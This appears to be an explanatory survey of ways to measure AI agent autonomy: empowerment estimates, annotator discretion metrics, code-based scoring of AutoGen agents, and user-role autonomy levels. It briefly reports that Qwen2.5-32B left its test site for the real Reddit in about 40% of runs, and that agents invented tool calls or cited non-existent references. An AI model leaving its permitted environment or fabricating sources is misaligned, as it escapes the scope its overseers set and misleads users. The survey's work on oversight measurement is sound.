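This would be a serious problem for the ledger task. The owner's instruction and the records are both part of the agent's environment. If the agent's software contains no randomness, then its starting state, the instruction and the data determine everything it does. Given the full history, its autonomy is zero under both the scripted and the loose instruction. But a predictable agent can still have discretion. For example, an assistant who always books the cheapest courier that meets the deadline is easy to predict but still chooses the courier.

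### Empowerment

A plan count gives equal credit to actions that change something and actions that do not. Empowerment counts only differences that the agent can later detect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations:

Empowerment = max *I*(next *n* actions; observation after *n* steps)

Here *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among possible sequences of actions. An agent that cannot affect what it observes has zero empowerment. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. In one simulation, an agent on a grid had a sensor with 16 possible readings. Near the centre, it could produce any reading within four steps, so its empowerment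 was log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Farther out, it could not travel far enough to produce every reading, and its empowerment was 2.81 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The page looks the same afterwards, but the person can feel which hand moved, so the answer depends on which observations count. In the ledger task, all 48 ways of collecting the three records have the same result if the agent observes only the records, so they add nothing to its empowerment. They add 5.58 bits if the agent also observes a log of its own tool calls, because it can then tell all 48 apart.

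Empowerment describes what an agent could do, whether or not anyone has permitted it. Access to the payroll would increase the ledger agent's empowerment even under the scripted instruction. Taking the maximum over only the permitted sequences of actions would make empowerment a measure of granted discretion, though it would leave out choices with no visible effect.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, replace the maximum with the agent's actual behaviour. Their "effective empowerment" is the average mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Effective empowerment therefore measures the influence an agent exercises.

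The difficulty with language models is that the same situation can appear in many wordings, and a program that counts situations would treat each wording as new. The estimation method, EELMA, gets round this in three steps:

1. A language model converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation get similar numbers.
2. A neural network learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys taken from other runs. It learns to do this from the current observation alone, and also from the current observation together with the action.
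3. The average difference between the two sets of scores estimates how much the action adds to the prediction.

The estimate does not use the agent's goals or rewards. In two text-based games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates for individual states correlated with the direct values at 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations, direct counting on the grid had a root mean square error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

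They then tested whether empowerment tracks task performance, measured as success discounted by the number of steps taken. The tests used WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which agents carry out tasks. Across four models, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, but the fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was higher than the 0.09 for action entropy.

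Three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 were compared on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, empowerment fell with size, because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and the resulting variety of error messages looked like influence. Across both kinds of task, the correlation with performance was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.54 for action entropy, but with only six data points.

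Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a proxy for capability, and the correlations support that use. The same correlations are a reason for caution in using empowerment to measure discretion, because effective empowerment depends on both what an agent decides and how skilfully it acts. When the researchers removed the prompt to reason step by step, for example, empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agent was free to make the same moves as before.

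An agent can also have high empowerment because it strays from its task. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B had quite high empowerment but performed poorly, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit.

### When instructions conflict or run out

A plan count assumes that an instruction clearly permits or rules out each plan. Instructions in the form of general principles often do neither, because two principles can conflict or none may apply. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measure how much judgement this leaves to annotators, human or AI, who compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to teach language models what people prefer.

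For each pair of responses, every principle favours one, favours the other or is indifferent. This gives three possible cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and no principle opposes it, so the annotator has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses, so the annotator has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response, so the annotator can choose freely.

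The researchers then measure how annotators behave. "Discretion arbitrariness" is the share of consensus cases in which an annotator with a preference picks the response that the principles oppose:

DA = Pr(annotator opposes the consensus, given a consensus and a preference)

"Principle supremacy" covers the conflicts. For two principles *c* and *d*, it is the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with *c*:

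PS(*c* over *d*) = Pr(annotator agrees with *c*, given that *c* and *d* conflict and the annotator has a preference)

From these shares the researchers calculate a priority weight *w* for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. They choose the weights so that 1/(1 + e^−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)) is as close as possible to the share of conflicts that the principle with weight *w*₁ wins against the one with weight *w*₂. "Discretion discrepancy" is then the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones.

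Buyl and colleagues applied these metrics to two sets of human judgements on safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (the part on harmlessness) and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or none favoured either response.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from humans, HH | Discrepancy from humans, PKU |
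| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before fine-tuning | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after fine-tuning | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

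A reward model learns to predict human preferences, and developers use its scores to train a language model. The reward models ranked the principles much as the human annotators did, but fine-tuning with their scores did not bring Llama-3 closer to the human ranking. On HH-RLHF, humans gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm.

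GPT-4o's tiny arbitrariness scores mean little because they mostly measure its agreement with its own labels of what the principles favoured. The human score of 28.9% is also in doubt because it depends on the same labels. Some annotators probably ignored a clear principle, but in other cases GPT-4o's label may have been wrong.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that going against a consensus is better described as misreading or ignoring the text. This fits the distinction between granted and exercised discretion, because annotators are granted no discretion where there is a consensus. Arbitrariness would then measure how often annotators exercise discretion they were not granted.

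Distinguishing the three cases could make a plan count more accurate. Suppose the owner of the shop adds three principles to the loose instruction: prefer original records to copies, use the most recent data and avoid bank charges. The preference for originals rules out the PDF copies, even though the instruction never mentions them, which halves the number of plans. If the data connection has newer figures than the website but charges for each request, the other two principles conflict, and the agent has to weigh them. No principle covers the choice between exporting the ledger and querying the database. The choice of bank connection and the choice of ledger method each add 1 bit to a plan count, but only the first requires judgement about what the owner wants.

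### What counts as one choice

Trivial choices can add more to the count than important ones. If the agent may save its work under any of 16 file names, the plan count rises by 4 bits, more than all three choices of method combined. Klyubin and colleagues address this by merging actions that have the same effect into one "logical action". This removes the choice of file name from the count if nobody looks at the names. But if only the corrected ledger counts as an effect, merging also removes the choice of methods and the order of collection, which are much of what the owner delegated.

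Another remedy is to weight each choice. Empowerment could help find the choices that open up new possibilities. In one experiment, Song and colleagues made an agent find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Valid login entries had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, and invalid ones had an average of −0.094. The negative value is an estimation error, because true empowerment cannot be negative, but the gap between valid and invalid entries is clear.

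Influence over future states is still different from importance. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. A wrong correction to the ledger may open no new possibilities for the agent and still cost the shop a lot of money. Someone who knows the stakes therefore has to set the weights, which requires some of the judgement that counting was meant to avoid.

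The total also depends on how finely the tester divides the work. Suppose the tester splits collecting each record into two steps, logging in and fetching, and the agent may switch between records after any step. The three pairs of steps can now occur in 6!/2³ = 90 orders instead of 6. With the 8 combinations of methods, there are 720 plans, or 9.49 bits instead of 5.58, although the owner has not given the agent any more discretion.

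Testers can at least state the level of detail they use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments, or settings, it passes to them. Two runs that query the accounting database for different dates match in their tools but not in their arguments. The paper's hypothesis is that agents are much more consistent in their tools than in their arguments. If so, entropy would be higher when arguments are counted.

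Comparing sequences exactly creates a related problem, because a single extra action makes two runs count as different. *GraphACM* (2026) avoids this by merging equivalent states from different runs into shared points on a graph and comparing the actions agents take at each point. If one ledger run reloads the bank's website before the download and another does not, the method can treat them as equivalent again once both have the statement. It also ensures that the compared actions were taken in equivalent situations, which matters because an agent's later decisions depend on where its earlier ones led.

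A tester can also repeat the calculation at several levels of detail. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* did this for entropy, using the raw text of actions, a standardised form, clusters of similar meaning and broad families of action. If one instruction permits every plan that another permits, and more, its count is never lower, however finely the tester divides the work. But if one instruction leaves only the methods open and another only the order, the division can determine which gets the higher count. With three collection steps, free choice of methods gives 3 bits and free choice of order gives 2.58. With six steps, methods still give 3 bits, but order gives 6.49.

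## Scoring an agent from its source code

Counting plans requires a formal description of what an agent may do. Part of that description exists in the orchestration code, the program that connects a language model to its tools and controls what happens next. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how to score agents by reading this code without running it.

They define autonomy as "decision autonomy", the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight. Their scheme covers both an agent's impact, which depends on what it can do and where, and human oversight of it. A high score can therefore reflect more power or less supervision as well as more discretion.

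### Five attributes and their settings

The researchers designed the scheme for AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents that converse and use tools. The scheme has five attributes, each with three levels. Actions and environment make up impact, and the other three make up oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
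| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Protected container | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Interactions fixed in advance | Flexible but finite interactions | No limit on interactions |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
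| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters mostly look up a few settings in the code:

- **Actions:** An agent scores higher unless the developer has explicitly turned code execution off. With code execution off, it scores middle if its prompt tells it to "execute the function", and lower otherwise.
- **Environment:** An agent scores higher if its code runs outside a Docker container, which separates the code from the rest of the computer. Inside a container, it scores middle if the developer has set up a web browser and lower if not.
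- **Orchestration:** Raters look for a cap on the rounds of a group conversation or on an agent's consecutive automatic replies. A cap above 1 scores middle, a cap of 1 or less scores lower, and no cap scores higher.
- **Human in the loop:** The setting has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three levels. A mixture of values across agents scores middle. Under "terminate", as AG2's *Conversable agent* explains, the agent asks for human input only when it receives a message that ends the conversation or reaches its reply limit.
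- **Observability:** Raters search the code for logging and for displays that show users what the agent is doing.

A missing setting is easy to misread because the framework supplies a default. In AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, a group conversation without a stated cap stops after 10 rounds, according to AG2's documentation, and a constant sets the default limit on automatic replies to 100. The scheme would score both as unlimited. Code execution is off by default in AG2's *ConversableAgent*, the basic agent, and on by default in its *UserProxyAgent*, which acts for the user. The scheme would score both agent types as higher for actions. If AutoGen had the same defaults during the pilot, some of its scores were too high.

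### The pilot

Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen and then reached a consensus on the scores. Five were among the most popular applications on GitHub, and the researchers chose the other five for their significance.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 |
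| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Letta and Langflow scored higher on every attribute except observability, where they scored lower. GraphRAG_Ollama, which answers questions about data, was the most constrained, with no score above middle. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which suggests that a framework's designers have a lot of influence over the agents others build with it. Composio was an exception because its code repeatedly overrode the default and ran outside a container.

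Composio and AutoGen Studio are also platforms on which users build their own agents. These agents have very different degrees of autonomy, so one score for a platform can't describe all of them.

Some of the results are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, no system scored "lower" on observability, but its table lists five "lower" scores and no "higher" ones. The table is probably right, because the paper's explanation, that open-source developers tend to keep logs, would account for the absence of "higher" scores. The scores for Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama are a more serious problem. As the paper describes them, each has one agent that involves a human and others that do not, so both should score "middle" for human in the loop, but the consensus scores were "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG_Ollama.

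### How well the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured reliability with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Complete agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the following invented example, three raters score five applications. The raters form three pairs, so each application contributes three comparisons.

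| Application | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Higher | Higher | Higher | 3 |
| B | Higher | Higher | Higher | 3 |
| C | Middle | Middle | Middle | 3 |
| D | Lower | Lower | Middle | 1 |
| E | Middle | Middle | Higher | 1 |

Observed agreement is 11 pairs out of 15, or 0.733. The 15 ratings include 7 higher, 6 middle and 2 lower, so chance agreement is (7/15)² + (6/15)² + (2/15)² = 0.396. Kappa is therefore (0.733 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.56.

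Kappa depends heavily on how the ratings are spread. Suppose 11 of the 15 pairs still agree, but each rater gives 13 higher ratings and 2 middle ones. Chance agreement rises to 0.769, and kappa falls to −0.15.

In the pilot, kappa was 0.64 overall. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, though nobody has shown that these cut-offs are right. Only orchestration and human in the loop individually reached that range. The last two columns below are estimates that assume the individual ratings were spread across the levels in the same proportions as the consensus scores.

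| Attribute | Kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated observed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

On these estimates, the raters agreed about actions nearly as often as about orchestration. Kappa was much lower for actions largely because eight of the ten applications scored higher, which made chance agreement more likely. The overall kappa is well above 0.54, the average of the five values, because combining the attributes spreads the ratings more evenly across the levels and so makes chance agreement less likely. The estimates imply an overall kappa of 0.66, close to the reported 0.64, so the assumption behind them is at least plausible.

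Actions were also hard to score because the code-execution setting does not cover everything an agent can do. Developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, and a rater then has to find those additions and work out what they allow. Raters scoring observability struggled to distinguish logs that help developers from information that makes users aware of what the agent is doing. Environment was hard to score because an agent in a container might still reach other systems through their APIs.

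With only ten applications, changing a few ratings would noticeably change any of these values. Kappa also does not account for the order of the levels, so a disagreement between lower and higher counts the same as one between lower and middle.

### Which attributes measure discretion?

Orchestration is the closest attribute to ordering discretion, but it is scored from a setting that limits how long agents interact, not the order in which they act. AutoGen controls the order with a separate option, described in Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat*. By default, a language model chooses which agent acts next. The developer can instead choose a fixed rotation, a random order, selection by the user or a custom rule, and can also restrict which agent may follow which. Two group conversations capped at 50 rounds both get the middle score, even if one follows a fixed rotation and the other lets the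 model choose. Scoring the ordering option would bring the attribute much closer to ordering discretion.

The actions available to an agent have some effect on its method discretion. An agent that can run any code has many ways to do each step, while one with a single tool for each step has no choice of tool. Even when an agent has several tools, its prompt can specify which one to use.

Environment concerns the damage an agent could do, and observability concerns supervision. Neither affects what the agent may decide about its task. Human in the loop also mostly concerns supervision, although the user can make the decisions if the agent consults them at every step.

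The scheme barely covers adaptation discretion. Flexible orchestration allows the interactions to change from run to run, but the score does not show whether they change in response to what the agent finds. How an agent falls back when something fails would be more relevant, but Cihon and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on the model and on conditions during use.

### How often an agent asks for approval

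Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that asks for human approval only after trying several search tools with one that asks after every mouse click. It is difficult to say which is more autonomous, and they suggest that the answer may depend on the kinds of action that require approval.

The agent that searches has more discretion between approvals because it can choose where to search, in what order and when to stop before the user can object. The other agent may choose each click, but the user can step in before the next one. This difference is a poor guide to risk, since a search usually changes nothing and a single click can send a payment. If the user approves every click without looking, the agent that clicks makes just as many decisions in practice.

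Counting the steps between approvals has the same weakness. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of the organisations deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a human intervened. Ten searches and ten corrections to a ledger would both fit within that limit.

Permissions for individual tools are more informative than AutoGen's human-input setting, which applies to the whole agent. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), users of coding agents can allow every use of a tool, approve each use or forbid the tool. The shop's owner could let the ledger agent read records freely but require approval for corrections, and a rater could score those permissions separately.

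An approval step may not involve a human. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes automatic approval in several coding agents, where a separate checker, usually a language model, decides whether the user's request authorises each action. Such an agent may never consult the user, but the checker can still block some of its actions. None of the three levels for human in the loop covers this arrangement.

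### What code can and cannot reveal

Reading an agent's code takes less work than building a realistic test environment, and the agent cannot do damage because it never runs. Developers can find a risky setting before release, and raters can apply the same rules to many agents or to successive versions of one.

Code also sets an upper limit on discretion. If an agent has no access to the payroll and no way to get it, a user can't delegate payroll decisions to it. Within that limit, the code shows only what the developer permits the agent to do, and the rest depends on the user's instruction.

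Exercised discretion is even harder to infer from code. *SoK* (2025), which examines trust and authorisation in agents, notes that an agent forms its plan as it runs, from instructions in ordinary language. The paper argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action, for any possible input, is equivalent to the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. This does not strictly apply to an agent with a firm limit on its steps, but someone would still normally have to run that agent to find out what it does.

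*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a security audit of agents' source code, suggests also recording prompts, tool calls and permission decisions during representative runs, then using these records to filter or rank the findings from the code inspection. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng and colleagues would instead measure the user's involvement.

### Since the pilot

Cihon and colleagues hoped to use AI to score every open-source application built on AutoGen, extend the scoring to other frameworks, and compare the scores with results from tests of running agents. No well-known study has done this with their five attributes, but later work has automated parts of the task.

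Stein used a language model to classify 177,436 publicly available agent tools as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). Human raters agreed with the model on 81% of these labels (kappa 0.7). Agreement was lower, at 72% (kappa 0.3), on whether a tool gave access to a narrow environment or an open one such as the web. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein notes that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, so this rise does not show that users delegated more discretion.

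In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated something closer to the orchestration score. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for loops in which an agent could keep calling a model or a tool indefinitely. It translates code from eight frameworks into a common form, traces how each output can trigger further steps, and checks whether an effective limit covers the whole loop. In 6,549 code repositories it reported 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68. Its warnings are therefore usually right, but these figures don't measure how many failures it missed.

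In one confirmed case, the agent could search the web for as long as the model generated search requests, because the code had an exit from an inner loop but no limit on the outer one. Hou and colleagues also found that developers sometimes place a limit outside the loop it should stop. Under the pilot's rule for orchestration, such an agent would get a middle score because its code contains a limit, even though the limit has no effect.

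Hou and colleagues mention another tool, AgentProof, which checks the structure of workflow graphs extracted from agents. Such graphs could help count plans, because each path through a graph is an order of steps that the code permits.

AutoGen no longer receives new features. According to Atlan's *What is AutoGen*, Microsoft put it into maintenance mode in October 2025, and two of its original creators run AG2 separately. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, in April.

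The pilot's rules would need rewriting for AutoGen's successor. According to a migration guide on Mintlify, AutoGen's newer agents stop after one round of tool use by default, whereas the successor's agents continue automatically, so code that omits the setting can need a different score in each framework. But the successor also has named patterns for coordinating agents, such as "sequential" and "group chat", which could make ordering discretion easier to score than a cap on rounds does.

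### Scoring the ledger task

Suppose a developer builds the ledger agent in AutoGen as a group of four agents. Three each collect one record, and the fourth compares the totals and corrects the ledger. A language model chooses which agent acts next, for up to 20 rounds. The agents can run code inside a container with a browser. They consult the owner only about when to stop, and the software keeps logs. The group scores "higher" for actions and "middle" for everything else.

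The table below starts from this version with the loose instruction and makes one change at a time. The discretion column uses the plan count, with two methods for each record.

| Change | Code score | Discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner replaces the loose instruction with the script | No change | Falls from 7.58 bits to 0 |
| The developer puts the four agents in a fixed rotation | No change | Falls to 5 bits |
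| The developer removes the cap on rounds | Orchestration rises to higher | No change |
| The developer moves the code out of the container | Environment rises to higher | No change |
| The developer removes the logs | Observability rises to higher | No change |

The code score fails the known-groups test as a measure of delegated discretion. It stays the same after both modifications that reduce the agent's choices, and it changes after three that do not affect them.

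Code inspection would work better if the developer wrote the owner's script into the program as a fixed sequence of steps, without a group conversation. Orchestration would then score lower, and a rater could see from the code that the methods and the response to each result were also fixed. But if the owner gives the script to the agent as an instruction, a rater needs to read both the instruction and the code.

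## Levels based on the user's role

Level scales rank a system's autonomy in a few ordered steps, and engineers used them long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, who published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978. The standards body SAE later defined six levels, from 0 to 5, for driving automation. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the human does everything at level 1 and the computer does everything at level 10. The lower levels differ in who chooses among the options, but some of the upper ones differ only in whether the computer reports what it did, so a single scale merges separate dimensions. ALFUS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for unmanned systems, rates mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans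 separately. Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *You Shall Not Pass!* still uses a single scale, because giving each task one level makes very different tasks comparable.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also has a single ladder, but it is meant to cover only one dimension. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "user" is whoever issues the request, so it can be another AI agent.

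The paper illustrates all five levels with one request, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT. The agent has the same abilities at every level: it can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who orders the steps | Who handles obstacles |
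| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | The user | The user | The user |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it | Both | The agent reports them and the user decides |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, but the user can request changes | The agent, unless the user objects | The agent, with information from the user |
| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | The agent, unless it gets stuck or needs approval |
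| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | The agent |

At level 1, the user decides to read reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user edits the agent's draft plan, gives the agent the reading and does the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for example if the agent starts citing references that don't exist.

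A level 3 user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take over. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent drops the analysis from its plan. At level 4, the agent shows its plan but does not wait for comments. It picks the datasets itself and contacts the user when a tool requires an access key. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. At level 5, the agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report. The user can only read a log of its activity or press an emergency off switch.

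For an open request like this one, the levels match delegated discretion fairly well up to level 4, as the agent gains control over methods, the order of steps and changes of plan. Moving from level 4 to level 5 adds much less discretion, because it mainly removes the user's chance to object.

Some of the boundaries between levels are unclear. The level 4 agent chooses a bullet-point format for the report and then asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues contrast this with level 3, where the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. But the format of a report is neither an obstacle nor a consequential action, so a rater could reasonably classify the request for confirmation as a level 3 consultation.

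Levels based on the user's role at least do not depend on how much of the code the developer writes. The levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rise both as the user gives less input and as the developer writes less of the code, although either can change without the other.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level without changing what the agent can do. A highly capable agent operates at a low level if it has to consult the user before every action. An agent that can only use a calculator may operate at a high level if it processes sums in the background all day.

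A higher level is not necessarily better. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work. Levels 1 and 2 suit people who want to learn, since someone practising a language gains little from an agent that does all the translations. Level 4 suits tasks with many minor decisions. Level 5 may make sense in a closed test environment, or where the material is so complex that users would introduce errors if they intervened.

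Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it.

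Certificates could help people who combine several agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign it work, and a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Certificates could also help people focus safety tests on the right parts of an agent, such as long-term planning at levels 4 and 5.

However, a lower level does not always mean lower risk. In one of the paper's examples, a level 5 agent can generate revenue on its own, while a level 4 agent can do so only if a user gives a simple approval. The two agents are about equally risky.

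### Assisted evaluation

An outside body would need a way to check the level a developer claims. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help:

1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, *T*.
2. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
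3. If it falls short, the user adds the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and keeps a log of it.
4. If the agent still falls short, the user adds level 3 help, such as preferences and expert advice, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches *T*.
5. The tester compares the log from the successful round with the descriptions of the levels and assigns one.

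It takes five rounds to establish that an agent is at level 1. To save time, a tester can start at the level they expect and then add or remove help.

This procedure has a problem. Suppose that on every task an agent has a 70% chance of success alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice.

| Threshold *T* | Assigned level |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 5 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 80% | 3 |

The agent and its design are the same in all three rows. If the developer installs a stronger model that succeeds on its own 85% of the time, the agent rises to level 5 in every row, although nobody has changed the user's role. The level therefore depends on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy.

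*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which the agent still succeeds more often than a set rate. This test makes the tasks harder and gives the agent no help. An assisted evaluation keeps the tasks the same and adds help, but it also looks for the limit of what the agent can handle.

The 70% is also subject to chance. If it comes from 50 independent attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%, which includes all three thresholds.

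An agent's evaluation result depends on its design as well as its capability. If the developer requires approval for every payment and no user is present, the agent has to stop at the first payment, however capable it is, so it cannot reach level 5 on tasks that involve payments. Feng and colleagues also write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement the agent requests. If only requests count, an agent that never asks for anything is at level 5 whether it succeeds 70% or 85% of the time, and the tester can report its success rate separately.

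This would solve the problem, but in the procedure they describe, the user becomes more involved whenever the agent fails, whether or not it asked for help. If a failing agent cannot accept help, further rounds change nothing and the procedure never assigns it a level.

Publishing the success rate at each level of help would be more useful than publishing a single level, because readers could apply their own threshold to figures such as 70% alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice.

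No well-known study has carried out the full procedure. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests agents with different amounts of human participation, but it excludes any scenario that an agent could complete in the same way on its own. That makes sense for studying cooperation, but it leaves out the tasks where an agent could most easily show that it belongs at level 5.

### The levels in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, is probably the largest published application of the five levels. It is not an independent test of the levels, because Feng also helped write the paper that introduced them. The annotators worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not run experiments.

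| Agent or type of agent | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Chat assistants | 1–3 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 |
| Claude Code | 1–4 |
| Browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents while a customer designs them | 1–2 |
| Enterprise agents in use | 3–5 |

Many of these ranges are too wide to be informative. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is close to a simple chatbot in planning mode, but with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking. A range of 1 to 4 rules out only level 5. Rating each mode separately would be clearer, as the enterprise agents show. A customer may configure one by hand and then leave it to run whenever an e-mail arrives.

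Comet is rated high because its interface makes it hard for users to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. They would have the same difficulty even if the request specified every click.

Translating between scales is also difficult. To be included in the Index, an agent had to reach at least level 2. Staufer and colleagues equate that level with another scale's description of a system that performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. That sounds more like Feng and colleagues' description of level 3, at which the agent plans and carries out most of the work and consults the user.

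### Do raters agree?

Nobody appears to have published a separate agreement figure for the five user roles. In the Index, annotators found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, or 2.7%, and settled them by discussion. But these entries covered 45 fields, including release dates and prices, which are much easier to agree on than a level of autonomy. Each entry was checked by a second annotator who reviewed the first one's answer, which is a weaker test than having two people assign levels independently.

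Results from other scales vary widely. *You Shall Not Pass!* reports a kappa of 0.94 for the five-level scale. The researchers classified developers' written answers using detailed rules based on signs such as a required approval or a right of veto, and they could place an answer between two levels.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) had two raters apply a different five-level scale of delegation. The raters chose the same level in only half the cases but never differed by more than one level. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. A one-level error could matter a lot for a certificate, because one level might be the difference between an agent that needs approval and one that does not.

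The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on when an agent consults the user, and people disagree about when it should. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose among four responses, such as acting or asking first. Agreement (kappa) between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. It rose to 0.47 to 0.60 when the only question was whether the agent should act.

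### The role a user actually plays

Users of the same agent may take quite different roles, including ones its developer did not intend. Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals the same data-science task, coding agent and model. Experts more often broke the task into parts and steered the agent, while novices more often delegated substantive decisions and reviewed the results superficially. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained, so asking users which role they play would be a poor substitute for observing them.

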